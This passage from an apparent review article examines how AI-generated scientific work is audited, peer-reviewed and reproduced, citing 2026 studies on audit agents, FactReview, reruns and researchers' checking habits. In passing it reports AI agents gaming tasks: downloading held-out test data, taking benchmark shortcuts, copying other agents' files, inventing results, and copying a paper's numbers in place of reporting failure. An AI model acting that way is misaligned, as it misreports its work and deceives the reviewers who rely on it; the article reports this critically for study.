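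The lower score shows how little an auditor can learn about a report's false statements from the report alone, not that the auditor reasoned badly. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, and "uncertain" counted as a miss, even though it is often the most an auditor can honestly say without a record.

Half the claims in this test were false, which makes an auditor's flags look more reliable than they would be in normal use. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. In a report with five false claims out of 50, it would raise about 6.6 flags on average, and about 27% of them would be false alarms.

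The layout of the record also affected how well the auditors did. When Queen and colleagues ran the same test on records from Kosmos and a general coding agent, the auditors did worse. One falsified claim from Kosmos gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the falsifier deleted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

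The test measures only whether a report matches the record, not whether the analysis was sound.

### Eight reviewers, one hour

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the audit agent helps people. They produced a paper from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models suggested 75 ways to falsify it. The researchers removed duplicates and errors that were too easy or too hard to find in the time allowed, then planted the remaining 36.

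Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, received only the paper and code, while the other four also received the run record and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, all four reviewers | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 of 36 | 3.5 of 36 |

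The difference is large, but it comes from eight people. Findings by the same reviewer are not independent, so the 54 findings are much weaker evidence than 54 findings from separate reviewers would be. Even if all four people with the agent had outscored all four without it, that result would occur by chance one time in 70. The system's developers also designed and ran the test.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the run record and how much from AI help in general, because the group without the audit agent had no access to the record and was not allowed to use any AI tools. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only that record. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI coding assistant would separate the two effects. The design may also have favoured an AI auditor, because errors generated by language models may be the kind that language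 models are good at finding.

Some of the other 19 findings in the audit group, and some of the 20 unmatched findings in the other group, may also have been real errors, because the paper came from an unfinished AI project and probably had faults that nobody had planted. Queen and colleagues report 14 times more "valid errors" in the audit group, but they counted only planted errors, of which the audit group found 14 and the other group found one.

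In one session, the audit agent wrongly flagged a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the objection when the participant pointed to a figure in the paper. Experts can evidently correct some false alarms. But an agent that yields too easily might also withdraw a sound objection when a confident reviewer disagrees.

Even with the agent, a reviewer found only about one in ten of the planted errors in an hour, so finding no further errors in that time would be weak evidence that a paper is sound.

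Audits of DiscoveryAgent's projects also exposed errors that nobody had planted. In the protein project, the system had downloaded the data reserved for its final test, and an audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with stricter controls. In a genetics project, an audit found that the system had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, grouping together all genes that start with "CD", for example. These cases show that auditing can find serious errors, but not how many it misses.

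### FactReview: more issues in less time

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, includes the comparison that the DiscoveryAgent experiment lacks. Its system lists a paper's claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code, which it runs where it can. It then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links to the evidence.

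One paper claimed that users could control computer-generated city scenes with written instructions. FactReview ran the code twice, asking for a "university campus" and then an "industrial district". Both times, the code sent the same description to the part of the program that draws the scene. A reviewer can confirm this by comparing two lines of output.

In the study of human reviewers, ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers, eight of them AI-generated. Three different students reviewed each paper: one without help, one with a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview.

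| Type of review | Known issues found per paper | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes |
| With a Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes |
| With a FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes |

With FactReview, the students found 68% more issues in 74% less time. This time includes reading the report and checking its evidence, but not producing the report. Much of the benefit came from having any capable AI report, since Codex alone reduced the time by 65% and accounted for 1.5 of the 3.8 additional issues.

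The list of known issues depended partly on FactReview, whose software proposed the candidate claims. Human annotators then removed invalid claims and added missing ones, but the list may still overrepresent the kinds of claims that FactReview extracts. The people who matched the students' findings to the list did not know which kind of help each student had received, which removes another possible source of bias.

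The students still missed most of the issues. Judging by the published totals, the collection that the 36 papers came from averages at least 23 known issues per paper. If those 36 are typical, students found at most about 25% of the issues without help and 41% with FactReview. On its own, FactReview identified 76% of known issues across 300 papers, so the students seem to have left out many that it had flagged. They may have kept only the important ones, or rejected some valid ones.

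False alarms are harder to count because the figure of 9.4 includes only issues on the list. In a separate comparison, students checked findings that were missing from earlier human reviews, without knowing which system had produced them. They accepted 84.6% of FactReview's findings and 72.9% of Codex's. They judged roughly one in seven of FactReview's findings to be wrong or impossible to confirm. The true share could be higher, since people sometimes accept a well-argued error.

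FactReview's "supported" label is also informative. FactReview gave it to 77.6% of the sound claims in the 300 papers and 6.8% of the faulty or doubtful ones, so the label multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by about 11 (0.776 ÷ 0.068). Codex's label multiplies them by about 5. Both figures depend on the same list of claims, and most of the papers come from machine learning, where reviewers can often inspect code. The system would have less to check in a laboratory study.

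### Forty-five scientists judge the critics

Kim and colleagues tested AI critics outside computer science. They collected 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals in the physical, biological and health sciences, along with human referees' pre-publication reviews. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists with matching expertise spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

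GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee on each paper. The other two AI reviewers scored about the same as that referee. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated referee, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised a problem that no human referee had mentioned.

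The scoring probably favoured the AI reviewers. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to choose their strongest, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The AI reviewers also had to quote evidence for each point, which human referees writing to an editor often don't do.

Here subfield experts checked each criticism, which is a better test than counting matches to a list of planted errors. But nobody has an answer key for these papers, so the experts' verdicts are still judgements. The AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms often came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, from losing track of material across long files, or from treating minor points as serious. A subfield expert will probably recognise a mistake about methods quickly, but a reviewer from a neighbouring field might miss it and could reject sound work as a result.

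The study compared the critics with each other and did not test whether a scientist who reads AI criticisms reaches better verdicts.

### AI reviews at a large conference

The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews on a much larger scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that all 22,977 papers in the main review process received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no score or recommendation, and each review cost less than a dollar.

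Authors and committee members then returned 5,834 survey responses about AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors, the largest gap in the AI's favour. But they considered the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

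These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and the survey did not establish whether the problems were real. An author may rate a review as technically strong because it is long and detailed, just as readers in earlier experiments trusted longer explanations more. It is also unclear whether the reviewers in the 14% changed their minds for the better. In a separate test with errors planted in published papers, the system detected far more of them than a single request to a language model did. This is stronger evidence that the system can find errors, but it doesn't show that reviewers made better decisions because of it.

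### When the critic makes the author's mistakes

A second model may overlook an error for the same reason the first one made it. Suppose an AI system's work contains 100 errors. A critic has a 90% chance of catching each of 80 ordinary ones, but only a 10% chance of catching each of the other 20, because it shares the assumption behind them. The critic would catch 74 errors on average.

If three critics each caught 74% of errors independently, together they would miss about two. But if all three share the same weakness, they miss about 15, nearly all of them among the 20:

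80 × 0.1³ + 20 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.1 + 14.6

A reviewer should be less reassured when three AI critics agree that a conclusion is sound than when three independent experts agree.

Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made similar criticisms far more often than two human referees did (21% of pairs, compared with 3%), even though the AI models came from three different companies. This overlap means that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than its number of comments suggests. It doesn't prove that the models miss the same errors, because similar criticisms can both be right. Sánchez's finding that models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions also suggests that their judgments overlap.

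AI reviewers don't share all the weaknesses of AI authors. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found. FactReview labelled 8.4% of the faulty claims in AI-generated papers as supported, compared with 4.4% for papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and 9.5% for papers from *Nature Communications*. AI authorship therefore does not by itself explain the missed errors.

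Using a different company's model as the critic is a sensible precaution against shared assumptions. Queen and colleagues did this when they had GPT-5.6 Sol audit a system that ran on Claude. But the falsified claims in their test contradicted a written record, so shared assumptions mattered little. A harder test would use methodological errors that the audited model made itself and human experts confirmed.

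The critic can also draw on evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgement. When Yue and colleagues removed the literature search from FactReview, the share of known issues it identified fell by 14.6 percentage points, more than when they removed any other type of check. FactReview also uses fixed rules to turn its evidence into a label. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence instead, the share of faulty claims labelled as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

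## Does sharing data, code and run records make conclusions reproducible?

The tests of DiscoveryAgent's auditor depended on a run record that the auditor could search. Other reviewers get the same benefit only if authors share their records. Sharing should also let anyone repeat an analysis and get the same result. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from social science papers by human authors.

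### Reproduction rates with and without the original materials

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, randomly sampled 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. They searched online for each paper's data and emailed the authors if they found none. They obtained data for only 144 papers (24%). For another 38, they could try to rebuild the dataset from the sources the authors had used.

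Analysts then tested claims from 143 of the papers. A claim reproduced precisely if every statistic matched, and approximately if the effects were within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. By these standards, Miske and colleagues found that 53.6% of the papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the rates for the papers with the most and the least to work from:

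| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 11% | 38% |

Papers with original data but no code fell in between, at 43% and 73%, according to an earlier version of the study with slightly different totals. These rates are rough because the group contained only about 22 papers.

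The analysts confirmed results at least approximately for 105 papers, which is 73.5% of those they tested but only 17.5% of the original 600. When a paper's data are missing, readers can't tell whether its results are right or wrong.

Even authors who share their code may not share enough for others to reproduce their results. Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg, sociologists at LMU Munich, requested the analysis code for more than 1,000 articles based on the European Social Survey. They received it for 35%, according to AlphaGalileo's *Improving reproducibility of social science research*. They then tried to reproduce 699 results from 100 of these articles and matched about half. They could not reproduce 23% because the materials were incomplete or poorly documented, and they got different numbers for another 26%, though the differences were often small. If about half the results matched across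 all the articles with code, the team could confirm only about 18% of results overall.

### Does sharing cause the difference?

The gap between 77% and 11% is an association, because most authors chose whether to share. Careful authors may be more willing to share and also make fewer mistakes. Suppose half of all authors are careful, and that 90% of careful authors' papers and 50% of careless authors' papers would reproduce whether or not anyone shared anything. If half of the careful authors share but only a tenth of the careless ones do, then for every 100 papers

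reproducible, among those with shared materials = (25 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 30 ≈ 83%

reproducible, among the rest = (25 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.5) ÷ 70 ≈ 64%

Sharing changes nothing in this example, yet papers with shared materials do 19 points better.

This kind of selection probably doesn't explain all of the 66-point gap. An analyst can see from the code which cases the authors dropped and how they defined each variable. Without the code, the analyst has to guess when rebuilding the dataset, and a wrong guess looks the same as an error in the paper. Sharing therefore almost certainly makes correct results easier to confirm. It is much less clear whether it also leads authors to make fewer errors.

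Journal rules offer somewhat better evidence, because authors who publish under a sharing rule have less freedom to opt out. Miske and colleagues compared papers by the rule their journal had:

| Journal's requirement | Papers with data available | Precisely reproduced, among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Share data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Share data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
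| Share both and pass a reproducibility check | 100.0% | 65.0% |

Data were available at least four times as often under any of the rules, but precise reproduction was less than twice as common. The larger difference is therefore in whether anyone has the data to check a paper.

Miske and colleagues call the evidence on reproduction "only suggestive". In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these rules, compared with 7% of journals in other fields. Economists and political scientists may also differ from other researchers in training or habits, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effect of the field. Papers that had passed a reproducibility check did no better than other papers under a rule, but only two of the 62 journals ran such checks in 2018, too few for a useful comparison.

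Researchers shared data and code more often for newer papers, but among the papers that analysts tested, newer ones were no more reproducible than older ones. The rise in sharing was modest and there were few tests per year, so this comparison could easily miss a real effect of sharing.

A more convincing study would follow the same journals before and after a new rule, alongside journals whose rules stayed the same, or randomly assign the requirement to authors. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, mention an audit of a management journal that recovered the reported results in most articles once authors had disclosed data and code. This high success rate is encouraging, but a comparison with similar papers is needed to show what disclosure contributed. Miske and colleagues point out that rules can also backfire, because authors who find a rule burdensome may post files that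 nobody else can use, which would raise the sharing rate and lower the reproduction rate.

### Wrong conclusions that reproduce perfectly

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that all required authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims reproduced, which shows what is achievable under mandatory sharing. The study had no comparison group without such a rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule helped.

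The research teams also tested robustness by changing the analyses in reasonable ways. Although the median effect was 99% of its original size, only 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant stayed significant and kept the same direction. Teams with more experience found lower robustness, so a result that passes a novice's checks may still fail an expert's.

Robustness did not correlate with data availability. This is a weak test, because every journal in the sample required sharing, so availability probably varied less than it would elsewhere. But there is no strong reason to expect a correlation, since posting the files lets other people discover that a result is fragile but doesn't make it less fragile. The GX7 result, for example, would reproduce every time, no matter how many other genes the system had tested.

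The project that produced Miske and colleagues' study also tested robustness and replicability. According to the Center for Open Science, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in their own way. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of analyses, no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and the opposite conclusion in 2%. Other teams repeated 164 studies with new data and succeeded for 49%, with effects less than half the original size.

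The measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one test may well fail another. People who forecast which findings would replicate were correct about 76% to 78% of the time on the best measures. A reviewer who wants to know whether a finding will hold in new data should therefore still judge the study itself, even after a successful rerun.

Gao and Xiao give a sharper example, using AI agents to check ten papers from a management journal. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten. They then tested robustness as follows:

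1. One agent lists the choices that the authors could reasonably have made differently.
2. A second agent removes the options it considers invalid and decides how to test for significance, before anyone has seen a result.
3. A third agent runs the remaining combinations.
4. A fourth agent checks the implementation, and nobody reads the results until it approves.

Depending on the paper, between 0% and 78% of valid analyses gave a significant result in the same direction as the paper's conclusion. The direction usually stayed the same, but the result was often no longer significant. Five of the papers described their result as robust when their own data did not support that.

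These percentages depend heavily on the second agent's judgement. For three papers, that agent rejected the authors' own main choice as invalid, and the authors might reasonably object. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the choice that overturned the result, but it doesn't show that the paper is wrong. Each assessment cost tens of dollars, so journals could afford to run many of them.

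### Rerunning the code is not rerunning the agent

When an AI system wrote the paper, a reviewer can repeat the work in two ways. The reviewer can run the saved code, which should give the same numbers because it contains every decision about exclusions, variables and statistical tests. The reviewer can also give the system the original question and data and let it start again. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the new run may define a variable differently and produce a different analysis.

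Shared code can reproduce an AI-generated conclusion perfectly even if the next run of the same agent would have reached the opposite one. Running the agent again tests robustness, because it is more like asking a second scientist.

Gao and Xiao measured how much such runs differ. They gave 150 Claude agents (100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6) the same ten years of trading data for a large stock fund. Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six features of the market. The table shows the spread of the estimates for three of these features, measured as the width of the range containing the middle half.

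| Feature | Median trend per year | Spread across all agents | Most influential choice | Spread among agents that made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 points | Count dollars or shares | 0.11–0.25 points |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 points | Use logarithms or raw values | 0.003–0.11 points |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Ignore or keep the sign of the measure | 1.45–2.73 points |

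Nearly all the disagreement about trading volume came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares, and a reviewer who knew which it had counted could predict its answer closely. No single choice explained much of the disagreement about market efficiency, and some choices changed the direction of the trend. A clear description of the method would therefore settle the disagreement about trading volume but not the one about market efficiency.

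Much of the spread in results was between the two models, because each tended to use certain measures. A reviewer who reruns only the original model may therefore see more agreement than the data justify. The agents also tried fewer approaches than human teams did in a similar earlier study, so even using both models can understate how much the results depend on method.

Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of the agents' estimates almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents copied the reports' methods. In trial runs without strict separation, some agents found and copied other agents' files. Agreement among several runs is independent evidence only if none of them had access to another's work.

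Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed one source of disagreement by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. Across three datasets and nearly 5,000 runs, the agents still often reached opposite conclusions. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the conclusions of the remaining runs still conflicted.

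This spread has several causes, since Bertran and colleagues used four models from 2025 and five versions of the prompt. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two prompts, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. A reviewer therefore needs the exact prompt to interpret a rerun.

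More detailed instructions can reduce the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method from one human team's study of whether football referees penalise dark-skinned players more often. The agents could depart from the method where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference in that analysis.

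One agreeing rerun is weak evidence that a conclusion is stable. Suppose an agent reaches a stable conclusion in 95% of runs and an unstable one in 50%. Then

one agreeing rerun multiplies the odds that the conclusion is stable by 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

five agreeing reruns multiply them by 1.9⁵ ≈ 25

Gao and Xiao's whole experiment cost $1,558, or about $10 per agent, so several reruns are affordable for many computational analyses. But reruns would not expose a mistake that the agent makes every time.

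### Opposite conclusions from defensible analyses

A person can also steer an agent towards a preferred answer without asking for anything improper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents short prompts that stated opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

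The two sets of agents reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents' conclusions still differed in the direction of their prompts, so at least part of the disagreement came from the choice of analysis rather than the data.

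Reviewers found little wrong with most of these analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40, with three people assigned to each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical published paper, and they often disagreed with one another.

The run records were much more informative. In the first round, agents with opposing prompts got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they searched for more models, and grew again when each agent chose which model to report. A reviewer with only the reported model's code could reproduce its result exactly but would learn none of this. With the prompt and all 100 models, the reviewer could see how unusual the reported model was.

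Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that an analysis drawn from the plausible ones would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If three of 100 plausible analyses do so, the m-value is 0.03. They estimate it by having AI agents generate and log many analyses of the same data. Among the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random.

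A low m-value is a warning, not proof of error. If most analysts overlook an important variable, an analyst who includes it may get an extreme result and be right. The estimate also depends on which analyses the agents consider, and Gao and Xiao found that agents consider a narrower range than people do.

### Does AI help people reproduce published work?

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves.

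| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance gave no measurable advantage on any of these tasks. The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. They found more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

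AI had little chance to raise the reproduction rate in the trial, because the organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only small changes to the code, and nearly every team without AI succeeded too. The result for major errors is more worrying for reviewers, because finding them requires judgement about the analysis. In an unplanned comparison, the teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, so the disadvantage of using AI may vary with the software used.

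The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at events between February and November 2024. The 37% therefore comes from an old chatbot used under awkward rules, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

A smaller study with a newer system found a clear gain in speed. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had five people attempt to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 50 attempts, half of them with GPT-5.4 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 unassisted attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did, so the true difference may be larger.

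The agent did most of the work in the 25 assisted attempts, mainly setting up the software and running the code. In 19 of them, it needed no help after the person had started it. It fully or partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles it met, while people working alone left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

All five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using AI. Nadgir and colleagues also had no independent answer key, so they could not judge whether the reproductions were correct. They note that people who reproduce a result by hand may understand the code and data better, a benefit their timings don't measure.

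The two experiments are compatible because one measured errors found and the other measured time. Newer agents may well have removed the disadvantage in finding errors, since students who used FactReview found more known issues than those without help. But a reviewer who reproduces a paper in half the time may not have examined it as closely.

### Agents that reproduce papers on their own

Coding agents can now do much of the routine work of reproducing findings without a person. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex completed 62.1%. Claude Code completed every task correctly for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

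Claude Code's overall score ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% over three runs. Results varied far more among agents that designed their own analyses, as one would expect, since the authors' code had already settled most of the choices for Claude Code. Many of the packages had missing software or file paths that worked only on the authors' computers. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

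The two agents had scored much closer together on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for rerunning scientific code. In Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version, with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four, including GPT-5.3-Codex, each scored 97.4%. CORE-Bench takes its papers from a platform that requires authors to supply a working software environment, so the quality of what they shared probably explains part of the difference.

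Agents may also have achieved some of the high scores without fully reproducing the results. While correcting the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 tasks in the original version, such as an answer that an agent could read from a saved file. In another case, an agent that could not find its data searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors' names from CORE-Bench's social science tasks, Claude Code's score dropped from 100% to 88.9% and Codex's from 100% to 76.5%.

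The most useful finding for reviewers concerns ten tasks that nobody could complete, because data or code were missing. The correct answer was to report this. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each task three times under three conditions:

| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct | Codex, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code supplied by the authors | 100% | 100% |
| The same files and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
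| The same files, the paper and a prompt to seek results close to it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that they could not reproduce them. The added prompt made Codex perform worse but did no further harm to Claude Code. Claude Code's rise from 19 to 21 correct answers out of 30 is too small to mean much. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten tasks. A reviewer who wants an independent check should withhold the reported results until the agent has finished, even though access to the paper slightly improved both agents' scores over all 221 tasks.

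The code's output and the log of commands are better evidence that an agent did the work than the agent's stated confidence. When Nadgir and colleagues repeatedly tested five Codex agents, 93% of the runs succeeded, but the agents' average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating successful runs from failures. Other AI systems were overconfident in earlier tests, so a reviewer can't correct the stated figures by adjusting them all in the same direction.

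Nearly all of the benchmark tasks came with files that someone had already run successfully. AI-generated papers may come with much less, as nearly all of those in *Into the Unknown* did, and an agent that repairs code well can't recover an experiment if nobody saved it.

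## How do scientists check AI results in practice, and how should they spend limited time?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave participants a task, an aid and a time limit. Scientists who use AI in their own work have to decide what to check and when to stop. Several studies from 2026 describe how they do this, but few tested whether the checks worked.

### What scientists ask for

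In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers explore literature and develop research questions with AI tools. Eleven were doctoral students, and their fields ranged from astrophysics to labour history. Each worked on a video call for 60 to 90 minutes, thinking aloud. They used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise papers.

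Participants mostly wanted to know where the material came from. Nine of the 15 complained that they couldn't see which sources a tool had used or how it had selected them. When a paper was missing, they couldn't tell whether the tool had excluded it as irrelevant or never found it. Seven objected that the tools' answers sounded equally confident whether or not the question had a clear answer.

Scientists in industry seem to want much the same. *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 81% of 150 scientists would trust an AI's suggestions only if they could review the underlying evidence. Sapio sells laboratory software, so it has an interest in finding this demand.

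### What they do

All 15 of Gautam and Choi's participants worked around the missing information. Some trusted papers by authors they knew, or looked at citation counts and journals. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. A familiar author is reasonable evidence that a paper is sound, but doesn't show whether the AI has summarised it correctly.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts of using and checking AI-written code. The accounts came from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each person described one recent task, usually done with ChatGPT, and how they decided the output was acceptable. The table covers the 506 accounts clear enough to classify.

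| How the researcher checked the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Drew on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a set of formal tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
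| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between researcher and AI from checks that bring in outside evidence. References, known results, colleagues and hand calculations appear in at most 99 of the 506 accounts (20%).

Outside evidence, such as a match with a known answer, is often much stronger. Suppose 95% of correct code runs without an error message, but so does 70% of incorrect code. A successful run multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. If 95% of correct code but only 10% of incorrect code reproduces a known answer, a match multiplies the odds by 9.5. One respondent got this kind of evidence with little effort by running the code on two small made-up data files with obvious answers.

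A quick check is sometimes enough, as when someone asks for red bars in a chart and can see whether they are red. But 31 of the 88 accounts about fixing faulty code mentioned only running it again. That shows the error message is gone, but the repair could still have damaged the analysis.

The researchers also rated their confidence in their own evaluation of the AI's output. This confidence was not significantly related to which checks they reported, or to how many (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). So when a scientist says "I'm confident the code is right", colleagues learn little about what the scientist checked. The researchers may have left some checks out of their short accounts, which would hide a real relationship. The study also didn't test whether the code was correct, and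 most of the researchers weren't using agents that run and test code themselves.

Usage logs don't depend on scientists' memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

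Some scientists already use a second AI for part of the checking. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists consulted a built-in AI reviewer somewhat more often than they drew on their own knowledge of the data or the field. The study did not assess whether their analyses were biologically correct.

Scientists ask for evidence but mostly report quick checks. The surveys covered different people, so they don't show that anyone asked for evidence and then ignored it. Gautam and Choi's participants often couldn't get the evidence, and other scientists may not have had time to look at it.

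### Output that arrives faster than people can assess it

In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), twelve AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce empirical papers. They worked in three teams with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT, and an observer in each team logged what happened to the AI's output. Of the 33 interactions logged, the teams accepted the output unchanged in one and modified it in five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

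A missing record doesn't prove that nobody evaluated the output, because people may have decided privately or the observers may have fallen behind. But two of the teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake would have done the most harm. Sankaran and Banerjee had no comparison team working without AI, so the deadline alone may explain the rush.

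A survey of 637 researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that many are falling behind on testing hypotheses. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing.

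Forty-six percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. At the rates Mitchener and colleagues assumed for Kosmos, that is enough to read seven papers but not to complete one data analysis.

### What a random sample can show

One way to use so little time is to check a few claims at random. If a share *p* of a report's claims is wrong, then

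chance that *n* random checks find at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

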